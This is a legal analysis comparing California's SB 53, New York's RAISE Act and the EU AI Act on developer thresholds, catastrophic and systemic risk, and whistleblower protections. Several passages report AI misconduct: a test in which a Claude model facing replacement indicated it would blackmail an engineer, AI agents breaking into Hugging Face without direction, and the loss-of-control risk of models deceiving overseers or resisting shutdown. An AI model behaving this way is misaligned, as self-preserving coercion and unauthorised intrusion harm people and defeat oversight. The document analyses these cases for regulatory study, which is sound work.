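| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs (New York, not California) | No | Yes |

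SB 53 requires risk-assessment summaries only from large frontier developers. Accounts of the law sometimes fail to distinguish these from other frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, describes the summaries as part of every frontier developer's transparency report.

The staff protections apply to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against them for reporting certain dangers or violations, and must inform them of their rights every year or display a notice at work. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees, so a smaller developer can face large legal costs even though the act's civil penalties do not apply to it. In this part of the act, catastrophic risk includes risk from any of the developer's foundation models, even those too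 small to be frontier models.

### Counting the group's revenue

The revenue test uses gross revenue, so a company can meet it while losing money. Neither act limits the figure to revenue from AI products or to sales within the state. Google DeepMind, for instance, has to count all of Alphabet's revenue, including advertising.

Deciding who counts as an affiliate is harder, because neither act defines "control". A parent company with most of the votes plainly has control, but a cloud provider with a fifth of the shares and a board seat may not. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. This could make a large difference to a laboratory controlled by an investment fund, because the other companies the fund controls would be affiliates too. A laboratory with several large minority investors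 should record why none of them controls it.

New York will require a privately held large frontier developer to name in its disclosure statement everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who owned that much in the previous five years. The state office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which should show outsiders which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

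Revenue is measured over the preceding calendar year, although Steptoe's summary says fiscal year. A company whose accounts run from July to June therefore has to recalculate its revenue for the calendar year. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in one year counts as large from 1 January of the next, and neither act gives it a grace period to write its framework.

A company can also become a large frontier developer in the middle of a year. One that already has $2 billion in revenue does so on the day it begins its first training run above the threshold. A smaller frontier developer probably does so on the day a high-revenue corporate group buys control of it, because the law is most naturally read as counting the previous year's revenue of all current affiliates. Such a buyer should have the framework ready before the deal closes.

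### Who is a provider in the EU

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* defines this as a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must do so under its own name or trademark.

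Under EU law, a retailer that pays a contractor to build a model and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if none of its staff trained the model. Under the state laws, the frontier developer is the person who trained the model, which would more naturally be the contractor. Public bodies can also be providers, whereas New York limits its definition of "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations.

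Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. According to the FAQ, this covers access through an online interface, downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. It also covers internal use that is essential for a product or service the company provides to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own model and used it only to decide on loans to European customers could therefore be a provider, even if nobody outside the bank could use the model.

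PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that when another company builds a developer's model into a product for the EU, the original developer stays responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A developer that wants to avoid the EU market should therefore write that exclusion into its contracts.

None of these tests depends on revenue. If its model has systemic risk, a ten-person company with no sales has the same duties under the Act as Google. The Code of Practice allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways, which may include relief from some reporting, but a small signatory still has to write a Safety and Security Framework.

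### Territorial reach and exemptions

SB 53 has no clause on its territorial reach. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that Governor Newsom presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders, but that describes a model for other legislatures to copy and does not settle which companies must comply. California can enforce the act only against companies with some connection to the state, and its courts generally presume that a statute does not govern conduct entirely outside the state. A developer with staff or customers in California should assume that the act applies.

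The RAISE Act's territorial condition is easy to meet. Under the New York State Senate text, a model must be "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That covers a model that a Manhattan team helped to train, or that runs on servers in Buffalo, even if no New Yorker can buy it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law more narrowly, as applying to developers who make their models available in New York.

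According to the European Commission, the EU rules apply to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

Only New York exempts universities. The exemption covers only accredited colleges and universities in New York State, and only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Gluck's comparison describes it more broadly. Researchers at Columbia would qualify, but researchers at Stanford would not, and neither would a company spun out of Columbia to sell a model. The act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York research institutions.

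SB 53's definitions do not mention universities, so a Californian university that trained a frontier model would apparently be a frontier developer. It would be a large frontier developer if tuition, grants and hospital income took its revenue over $500 million, and the University of California takes in far more than that. A public university could argue that it is not a "person" under the act, which does not define the word. The question is theoretical for now because no university can yet afford the training run needed for a frontier model.

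SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency, according to AGORA's copy of the act. New York's act has no such clause.

In the EU, a provider that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence is normally exempt from preparing technical documentation and appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The California and New York laws have no exemption for open weights.

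A developer that publishes its model's weights also cannot easily keep the model out of a particular state or country. New York's act covers models operating in the state and does not specify who must operate them, so a developer in another country can expect the act to cover its open-weight model once somebody in New York runs it.

### Four companies

Suppose each of the following companies has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The first three offer their models in California, New York and the EU.

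| Company | California framework | New York framework | EU framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing company: revenue of $430 million in 2025 and $620 million in 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, already |
| Start-up: revenue of $40 million, controlled by a $5 billion group | Yes, already | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, already |
| Independent laboratory: revenue of $90 million, no affiliates | No | No | Yes, already |
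| Foreign developer: serves only the EU | Probably not | No | Yes, already |

In the last column, "yes" means a Safety and Security Framework for a company that has signed the Code of Practice, and an adequate alternative for one that has not.

The growing company is not large in 2026, because its status that year depends on its 2025 revenue. It publishes basic transparency reports and reports incidents. From 1 January 2027, it needs a framework in California and New York, and a disclosure statement in New York. It will see from its sales that it has crossed $500 million well before the end of 2026, so it should start writing these documents then. If revenue fell to $480 million in 2027, the company would stop being large on 1 January 2028.

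The start-up is a large frontier developer because the group's revenue is added to its own. The parent has not trained a frontier model, so the duty to publish a framework falls on the start-up. The group's lawyers can write the framework, but it has to appear on the start-up's website and describe what the start-up does. If the group held 30% of the start-up's shares without controlling it, the start-up would be in the same position as the independent laboratory.

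If the independent laboratory stopped selling in the EU, none of these laws would require it to have a framework, even though its model used three times the state compute threshold and thirty times the EU's. Its American transparency report would give the model's languages and intended uses but would not have to mention any risk assessment.

A Canadian developer with $1 billion in revenue would be a provider in the EU and would need an authorised representative. New York's RAISE Act would not apply as long as the model had no developers, users or servers in the state. A single paying customer there would bring the company under the act, and it would then need a New York framework from 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 covers the company on a literal reading, since the company meets both the compute and revenue tests, but California would struggle to enforce the act against a company with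 no connection to the state.

### The argument over company size

The usual argument for a revenue test is that it spares small companies. California's legislature said in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Anthropic similarly argued in its letter of support, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also approves of the law's limited scope, which it considers clear.

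Anthropic's argument supports a compute test better than a revenue test. The law already excludes companies that have not trained a powerful model, so the revenue test affects only those that have. On the Commission's assumptions about chips, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $110 million, and the independent laboratory's model would have cost about three times as much. A company that can raise that much can afford to write a framework. Carrying it out costs more, because the company must test its models and secure their weights, but one would want these precautions from anyone with such a model.

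The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They said that small companies can build influential and potentially dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The three groups represent many large technology companies that would like their smaller rivals to face the same rules. They also described the bill as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic information.

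Removing the revenue test would not have brought DeepSeek's R1 under SB 53, even though the California committee named it among modern frontier models. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations for that training, which is far below California's threshold and also below the EU's.

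The expert group that Newsom convened had raised the same concern in a report that the trade associations quoted. The group warned that thresholds based on a company's properties "may inadvertently ignore key players" and could also catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids catching such companies, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But the law can still miss key players, such as the independent laboratory.

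A test based on spending would cover that laboratory. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that New York's original compute-spending test could cover different companies from California's revenue test. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan proposal, House Bill 4668, that has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Outsiders would find such spending hard to check, but a private company's revenue is not always public either.

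A spending test would also fit SB 53's aim better. The California Department of Technology is to review the definition of "large frontier developer" each year so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". Revenue is a poor measure of resources because an AI company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the definition.

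## How California and New York define catastrophic risk

A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the term much more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A risk counts only if it meets all six parts of the definition. The table lists these parts, using AGORA's text of SB 53.

| Part of the definition | Example that meets it | Example that does not |
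|---|---|---|
| A foreseeable and material risk | Tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent | A critic describes a danger that no test, incident or research supports |
| From a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model | Thieves copy the model's weights from the developer's servers | The thieves train a small model of their own |
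| The developer's activity will materially contribute to the harm | The model solves a problem that had defeated the attackers | The attackers use the model only to translate an invoice |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries | Exactly 50 deaths and exactly $1 billion in damage |
| A single incident | One release of a virus | Sixty unrelated poisonings by sixty different users |
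| One of three listed kinds of conduct by the model | The model attacks a power grid with nobody directing it | The model helps a terrorist design a truck bomb |

### The source of the risk

The four activities cover most of a model's life. An accident during training comes under development, theft of the weights under storage, and a company's own work with an unreleased model under use. Deployment does not include giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If a model caused a disaster while an outside evaluator was testing it, the risk would have to arise from the developer's development or use of the model to qualify, and a court would probably accept that it did.

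The model need not be the only or main cause of the harm. Gluck notes that New York's original act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it, and that the amended act dropped both conditions. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes the test as whether the developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm. This is inaccurate because "could" is looser than the statute's "will", and "cause" is stricter than "materially contribute".

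Three trade associations wanted California to exempt developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified, but the enacted text has no such exemption. If an outsider retrains a published model and someone then uses it in an attack, the original developer's responsibility depends on whether the developer's work still contributed materially to the harm.

### The size of the harm

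The casualty threshold is more than 50 people, so the minimum is 51. Many summaries get this slightly wrong. Gluck's chart, for example, gives "50+" people and "at least" $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries are most naturally added together, because the threshold is a number of people. Neither act defines a serious injury. Casualties and property damage are separate thresholds that can't be combined, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither.

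Property can be tangible or intangible, so it should include software, data and money. It is less clear whether purely commercial losses count. Suppose a cyberattack closes several ports for a week and costs businesses $3 billion in sales, but destroys nothing. On a literal reading, lost sales are not damage to property or loss of property, so the attack would fall outside the definition.

### The three kinds of conduct

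A forum summary, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, calls the three kinds "CBRN uplift, autonomous crime, or loss of control". CBRN uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The model need only provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one of these weapons, even if a human directs every step. Conventional weapons are outside the clause, so the truck bomb in the table does not count, however many people it kills.

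Crimes and cyberattacks count as catastrophic risks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This appears to exclude much hacking. For example, a criminal gang might have a model write malware, after which the gang picks the targets and launches an attack that causes $2 billion in damage. On the natural reading, this is not a catastrophic risk under either act, because humans supervised the model throughout.

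The narrower reading, which excludes a model supervised by a criminal, seems right because the legislature put the word "assistance" in the weapons clause and left it out of this one. One can argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful", since the phrase refers to people who are trying to keep the model safe. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for the September hearing, gives this broader reading some support, because its example of a cyberattack includes a model that writes virus code, which is help rather than independent action.

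The only listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense. Gluck's chart replaces the list with "any crime", and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) leaves out extortion. The test is whether the conduct would be one of these crimes if a human had committed it. Murder normally requires a guilty state of mind, so a model that runs a chemical plant and kills 60 people through a simple error is probably outside the clause. A court would have to decide what counts as intent for a model.

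The remaining kind of conduct is evading the control of the developer or user. Mondaq adds that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but that phrase comes from the definition of a critical safety incident. If it applied here, the definition of catastrophic risk would be circular.

A model's bad conduct does not count as a catastrophic risk unless it could lead to large-scale harm. The committee describes a test in which researchers told a Claude model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model indicated that it intended to blackmail the engineer. A human who did this could be guilty of extortion, but the harm from blackmailing one person falls far below either threshold.

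### What the definition excludes

Information does not count if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a list of lethal doses found in any toxicology textbook. The reasoning comes from the expert group Governor Newsom convened, which advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger that foundation models add beyond that of older technologies such as search engines.

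Cases are harder to judge when a model combines public facts into something new. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasts a search engine, which might point someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model that can guide a user through making a previously unknown one. It also describes a classroom exercise at MIT that explored whether chatbots could help people without specialist training. Within an hour, the students had identified four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for making them, and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The names of dangerous pathogens are public, but the whole plan is probably not available elsewhere in "substantially similar form".

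The alternative source cannot be a foundation model, so a developer can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* paraphrases the condition as information accessible without a "frontier model", which would wrongly let the developer point to a smaller chatbot. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, even if the methods are well known.

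Both acts also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military operation that uses a frontier model. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or the actions of state police or a foreign army. It is less clear how the acts treat a private contractor working for a federal agency.

Another exclusion covers harm from a frontier model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, it would apply if a hospital used a model to draft letters and a separate, faulty program harmed patients by setting the wrong drug doses. This exclusion adds almost nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

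A fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and lowers the victim's stock market value by $4 billion, only the $300 million counts. Goodwin's list of exclusions omits this one, perhaps because it is in a separate section near the end of the act. The committee lists the equity rule, the federal exclusion and the public-information exclusion among the late changes that lawmakers made to address opposition.

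### California's and New York's wording compared

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Gluck both treat California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk as the same. The definition in the New York State Senate text differs from California's only in punctuation, number style and an added "or" in each list, but some surrounding provisions could affect how it works.

| Point | California | New York |
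|---|---|---|
| Number of people | "50" | "fifty" |
| Amount of damage | In words and figures | In words only |
| Lists of conduct and exclusions | Items end in full stops | Semicolons, with "or" before the last item |
| Loss of equity value | "does not count" | "shall not count" |
| Compute figure for a frontier model | 10^26 | Printed as "10º26" |
| Meaning of "person" | Undefined | Individuals and nongovernmental bodies |
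| Territory | No clause | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Responsibility of others | No clause | A large frontier developer may argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible |
| Interpretation | An instruction to construe the act liberally | No such instruction |
| Separate definition for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The clause on responsibility gives a developer an argument in a dispute over an incident, but perhaps a weak one. Even if the developer showed that a hospital's negligence led to most of the deaths in an attack, its model might still have contributed materially to them.

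SB 53's instruction that courts construe it liberally to achieve its purposes may matter more, because it would help California's Attorney General argue that a doubtful case is covered. New York's article has no such instruction, so courts in the two states could read the same words differently.

### The separate definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice. The version described so far applies to frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The second, in section 1107 of the Labor Code, applies to protections for staff who report dangers. It uses "foundation model" wherever the first uses "frontier model", so the protections also cover staff who report dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models.

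The Labor Code version also has "if committed by a human" instead of "if the conduct had been committed by a human", and "where" instead of "if" in the exclusion for other software. Neither change affects the meaning.

The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident differs more from the main version. Under the main version, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code also counts access that results in damage to or loss of property, with no minimum amount. Its chapter does not repeat the rule that property can be intangible, so it is unclear whether lost data would qualify.

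The mismatch probably comes from earlier drafts. In the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's main definition also referred to a foundation model. The September amendments excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, but the whistleblower provisions kept the older term. This may have been an oversight, but the Labor Code definition uses the newer term "frontier developer", and the chapter's title refers to "Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models", so the difference may be deliberate. Either way, a court would probably apply the words as written.

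Suppose a frontier developer also sells a small model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, and an employee responsible for safety tests finds that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer's framework does not have to cover this model, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models. But if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, the developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

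If the employee loses their job and shows that the report was a contributing factor, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

A large frontier developer must also accept concerns about the small model through its anonymous reporting channel. It must send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. The directors may therefore learn of a danger that is not in the company's published framework.

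The protection covers employees who work only on small models, because the Labor Code defines covered employees by their responsibility for critical safety incidents and uses its own, broader list of those incidents. This chapter does not protect staff at a company that has never trained a frontier model, even if they work on an equally dangerous small model. They must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law.

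The California Chamber of Commerce and the two technology trade associations that joined its letter objected that "specific and substantial danger" is inherently subjective, especially in research, where people may disagree about what is risky. They preferred protections tied to illegal acts, which they considered a clearer standard. But the expert group had pointed out that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The expert group's point seems stronger. An employee who finds a serious danger in a small model may have no legal violation to report, since most of SB 53's duties don't apply to that model.

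### What the terms leave open

Neither act specifies how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable and material". Considering severity as well as probability fits the acts better than considering probability alone, because both legislatures called in their findings for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The risk might seem immaterial judged only by its probability, but it amounts to ten expected deaths a year, which is hard to call immaterial.

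It is also unclear whether a developer should judge the risk before or after applying its safeguards. The framework must set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and then describe mitigations, which suggests assessing the model's capabilities without safeguards first. But the definition concerns the risk from deploying the model, which developers normally do with safeguards in place.

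"Single incident" is just as uncertain. A virus that spreads through 40 cities after one release is presumably a single incident, even if people die over several months. But a model running a scam without human supervision might take $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total. If each deception is a separate incident, the loss from each one is far below the threshold.

The bill's history supports that narrow reading, because lawmakers removed the July draft's reference to a "scheme, or course of conduct". But a single deception rarely causes a billion dollars in losses, so under the narrow reading the words "theft by false pretense" would rarely apply. A sensible compromise would be to treat harm as one incident when all of it results from one instruction or one continuous operation, but no court has ruled on the question.

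Gluck describes "expert-level" assistance as "a relatively high standard", but neither act explains how to measure it. It could mean answering written questions as well as a virologist, or enabling a novice to do laboratory work that normally requires a virologist, and a model could do the first without the second. The committee explained that the listed capabilities would previously have required expert knowledge, which suggests the test is whether the model can replace an expert the attacker lacks. That reading leaves out a trained scientist who uses the model to work faster, although the statute's words could cover that case.

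California's regulators have offered little help with these terms. The reporting page of the state's Office of Emergency Services, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for incident reports and risk-assessment summaries and refers readers to the bill, without explaining any of the terms. Each incident report must include the reasons the incident qualifies, so the agency will gradually collect developers' interpretations. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised, aggregated information. The Department of Technology's annual review of definitions does not include catastrophic risk.

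New York is better placed to settle what the terms mean, because the office that runs its scheme can make rules to implement the act. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets quarterly deadlines for large frontier developers to submit summaries of internal-use risk assessments. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks. These reviews would give the office a chance to question how companies have interpreted the definition.

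The department has also published two letters on frontier AI. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as advice to the firms the department regulates on defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They are easy to mistake for guidance on the act.

In the meantime, developers have to choose their own interpretations. Both acts allow them some leeway, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

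## How the EU defines systemic risk, and where it overlaps with catastrophic risk

Developers can't apply California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk in the EU. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines without listing specific conduct or setting numerical thresholds for harm.

Article 3(65) of the Act defines the term in one sentence. In the European Commission's text of the article, a systemic risk is one that:

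- is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models
- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole
- can spread at scale along the value chain

### What the parts of Article 3(65) mean

Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A very unlikely disaster can therefore qualify, and so can a milder harm that is almost certain to affect a great many people. The state definition can cover the disaster but not the milder harm.

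A risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if it comes from what the most advanced models can do and weaker ones cannot. Writing spam is not such a risk, because models from years ago can do it well. It is less clear whether a risk qualifies when weaker models pose it to a lesser degree. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists "increases with model capabilities" among the characteristics that point towards a systemic risk, which suggests that a difference of degree can be enough.

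The EU and the states therefore measure danger against different baselines. A developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer under the state laws by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Under the AI Act, however, a provider can at least argue that a risk is not specific to advanced models if much weaker ones pose it equally. Similarly, the Code's security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

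The "Union market" is the EU's single market, in which goods and services move between member states. Article 3 does not define "significant". A risk can meet the test through reach alone, for example if thousands of European hospitals and banks run software that depends on one model and would all fail if the model did. Otherwise, it must involve actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to one of the five listed interests, so a provider has to consider harms that have not yet happened.

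The value chain runs from the company that makes a model, through the companies that build it into products, to the people who use those products. A flaw in one popular model can reach all of them. The clause about spreading could grammatically describe the risk, the impact or the harmful effects, and the Code applies it to the impact. The clause fits biological weapons awkwardly, because an epidemic spreads through infection, not software. The sensible reading is that the model's dangerous help spreads along the chain, since anyone who can reach the model through any product may be able to get that help.

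### The four risks every signatory must assess

Two careful providers working only from Article 3(65) could list quite different systemic risks. The Code of Practice reduces this problem by specifying four risks that signatories must always assess. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

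The European Commission's Code describes the four risks as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model enables an attack or accident, for example by making it significantly easier for a malicious person to design, obtain or release a weapon, or by significantly increasing the harm the weapon could do.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
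- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding flaws in software automatically or writing the code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The Code's wording is broader than that of the state laws, even where they cover the same subjects. It includes accidents with dangerous materials as well as attacks, and a model's help with a weapon need not be "expert-level". It also covers cyberattacks that people direct. Unlike the state laws, it sets no minimum harm for loss of control.

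Harmful manipulation is the hardest of the four risks to distinguish from ordinary persuasion, such as advertising and political campaigning. The Code emphasises long exchanges with a model and influence that people do not know about or cannot reasonably detect. An openly labelled car advertisement would presumably fall outside the definition, even if a model wrote it and millions of people saw it.

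### How signatories look for other systemic risks

The four specified risks are a minimum. For each model, signatories must also:

1. List the risks that could come from the model under the five headings of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. Decide which of them are systemic.
4. Develop scenarios for every systemic risk, including the four specified ones, that show how it might materialise.

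To compile the list, signatories use general research, information about the model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel. They must also draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, privacy, discrimination, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, the concentration of power, intimate images made without consent, and false content. Goodwin observes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk rather than on bias, misinformation or privacy, all of which the Code's examples cover.

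However, an example counts as a systemic risk only if it has the three essential characteristics that the Code takes from Article 3(65). Six further characteristics strengthen the case but are not required: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage.

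When signatories consider the sources of a risk, they look at a model's capabilities and its tendencies, such as inventing facts or acting without regard to the law. They also consider its circumstances, such as the tools it can use, how many people use it and how closely anyone supervises it.

Suppose a provider is considering whether people might become emotionally dependent on chatbots built on its model. This risk falls under public health. It could have a significant impact on the EU market if tens of millions of Europeans used such chatbots, and it could spread along the value chain if many companies built companion apps on the same model. It is harder to tell whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It probably is if the new model's longer memory and better grasp of a user's moods make the dependence markedly stronger, but probably not if much weaker models create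 the same dependence.

The provider must describe this process in its model report to the AI Office, so the office can ask why a risk is missing. Limited evidence does not always justify leaving a risk out, because the Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. Signatories also accept that they should take account of current trends in adoption and development.

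A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must apply Article 3(65) without these lists. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code a useful signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from such providers too. Any provider, whether or not it has signed, would therefore need a very good reason to ignore one of the four specified risks.

### Why there is no casualty or damage figure

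Article 3 and the Code's lists of risks do not explain why the EU sets no numerical threshold for harm, so any explanation has to come from how the rules work. The most obvious explanation is that harm to several of the protected interests is hard to count. A legislature can choose a number of deaths, but there is no obvious number of misled voters or violated rights that separates a systemic risk from a lesser one. A threshold limited to casualties and property damage would have left out these harder-to-count harms.

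The EU definition also needs less precision, because identifying a systemic risk only begins an assessment, and the Code expects scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk. A provider can include a doubtful case and give it modest attention. In California and New York, the figures determine which risks a framework must address, and a risk that could never reach them is excluded, however likely it is.

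Later in the process, providers that sign the Code must make their own estimates of the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The Code lets them express these estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", in a grid, or as ranges of percentages and euros. As CSET notes, providers also decide how much risk is acceptable, using risk tiers that they must define in advance.

The Act also imposes duties for much smaller harms. Under Article 3, a "serious incident" includes one in which an AI system leads to the death of a single person. Signatories have 10 days to report a death to the AI Office, according to METR. The provider must report the death even if it reflects an isolated fault in one product and reveals no systemic risk.

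### Six scenarios

The table applies both definitions to five invented cases and one real one. It assumes that all the laws cover the developer and the model, and that the invented harms happen in the EU.

| Scenario | Catastrophic risk (California and New York) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen release that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes: biological risk |
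| A group uses a model to manipulate millions of voters before an election | No: none of the listed conduct, casualties or property damage | Yes: harmful manipulation |
| Criminals direct a cyberattack, with a model's help, that causes $2 billion in damage | Probably not: people supervised the model | Yes: cyber offence |
| A model's bad medical advice kills 400 people in 400 separate cases | No: not a single incident, and not listed conduct | Possibly: another risk to public health |
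| A company's shares lose $5 billion in value | No: loss of equity value does not count | Not by itself |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Conduct fits, but the reported damage does not reach the figures | Yes: cyber offence, and perhaps loss of control |

Both definitions concern risks, so a developer also has to consider what could foreseeably have happened. If the pathogen had killed 45 people and injured nobody else, the harm would have been below the states' threshold. But the developer could hardly leave the danger out of its state framework, because a model that can help someone kill that many people can foreseeably help someone kill more.

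The election campaign falls outside the state definition at any scale. If the model ran without supervision and tricked voters out of their savings, the theft might count, but the change in their votes would not. An election in the United States might have little effect on the EU market, but the provider would still have to assess the model's ability to manipulate, because the same manipulation would presumably work on European voters.

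Under the state laws, whether the cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk depends on whether a criminal's supervision is "meaningful". Supervision does not matter under the EU's Code, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables. Using a model to guess a neighbour's password is too small and simple an attack to be a systemic risk.

The 400 deaths are harder to classify under the EU definition. Bad medical advice is not one of the four specified risks, so the provider would have to find it through the identification process. The risk clearly concerns public health and can spread through every health app built on the model. It is less clear that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, since older models also give bad advice. But people may trust an advanced model with decisions they would never have left to an older one, in which case the higher capability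 is part of the cause.

California and New York both exclude a fall in share prices. New York does so in a one-sentence section, *Loss of equity* (New York State Senate, 2026). The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier version of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property", which could have included shares. The current exclusion covers only a loss of value, so if an unsupervised model stole $1.5 billion of shares from brokerage accounts, the theft should count because the owners would have lost property.

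The AI Act has no such exclusion, but one company's falling share price would rarely have a significant impact on the single market. A market crash could have one, for example if hundreds of financial firms relied on the same advanced model and its errors led them all to sell at once. The provider might have to treat that as a systemic risk to economic security.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. No person directed the break-in, so it fits the states' clause on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the reported damage does not reach either of the states' thresholds.

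For its framework, OpenAI also has to consider whether a similar attack could foreseeably exceed either figure. An incident that causes little damage can still be good evidence of a catastrophic risk. Many developers download files from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered those files could do much more harm than one who only got in. Whether OpenAI's agents could have altered the files is a factual question that the amount of damage in July doesn't answer.

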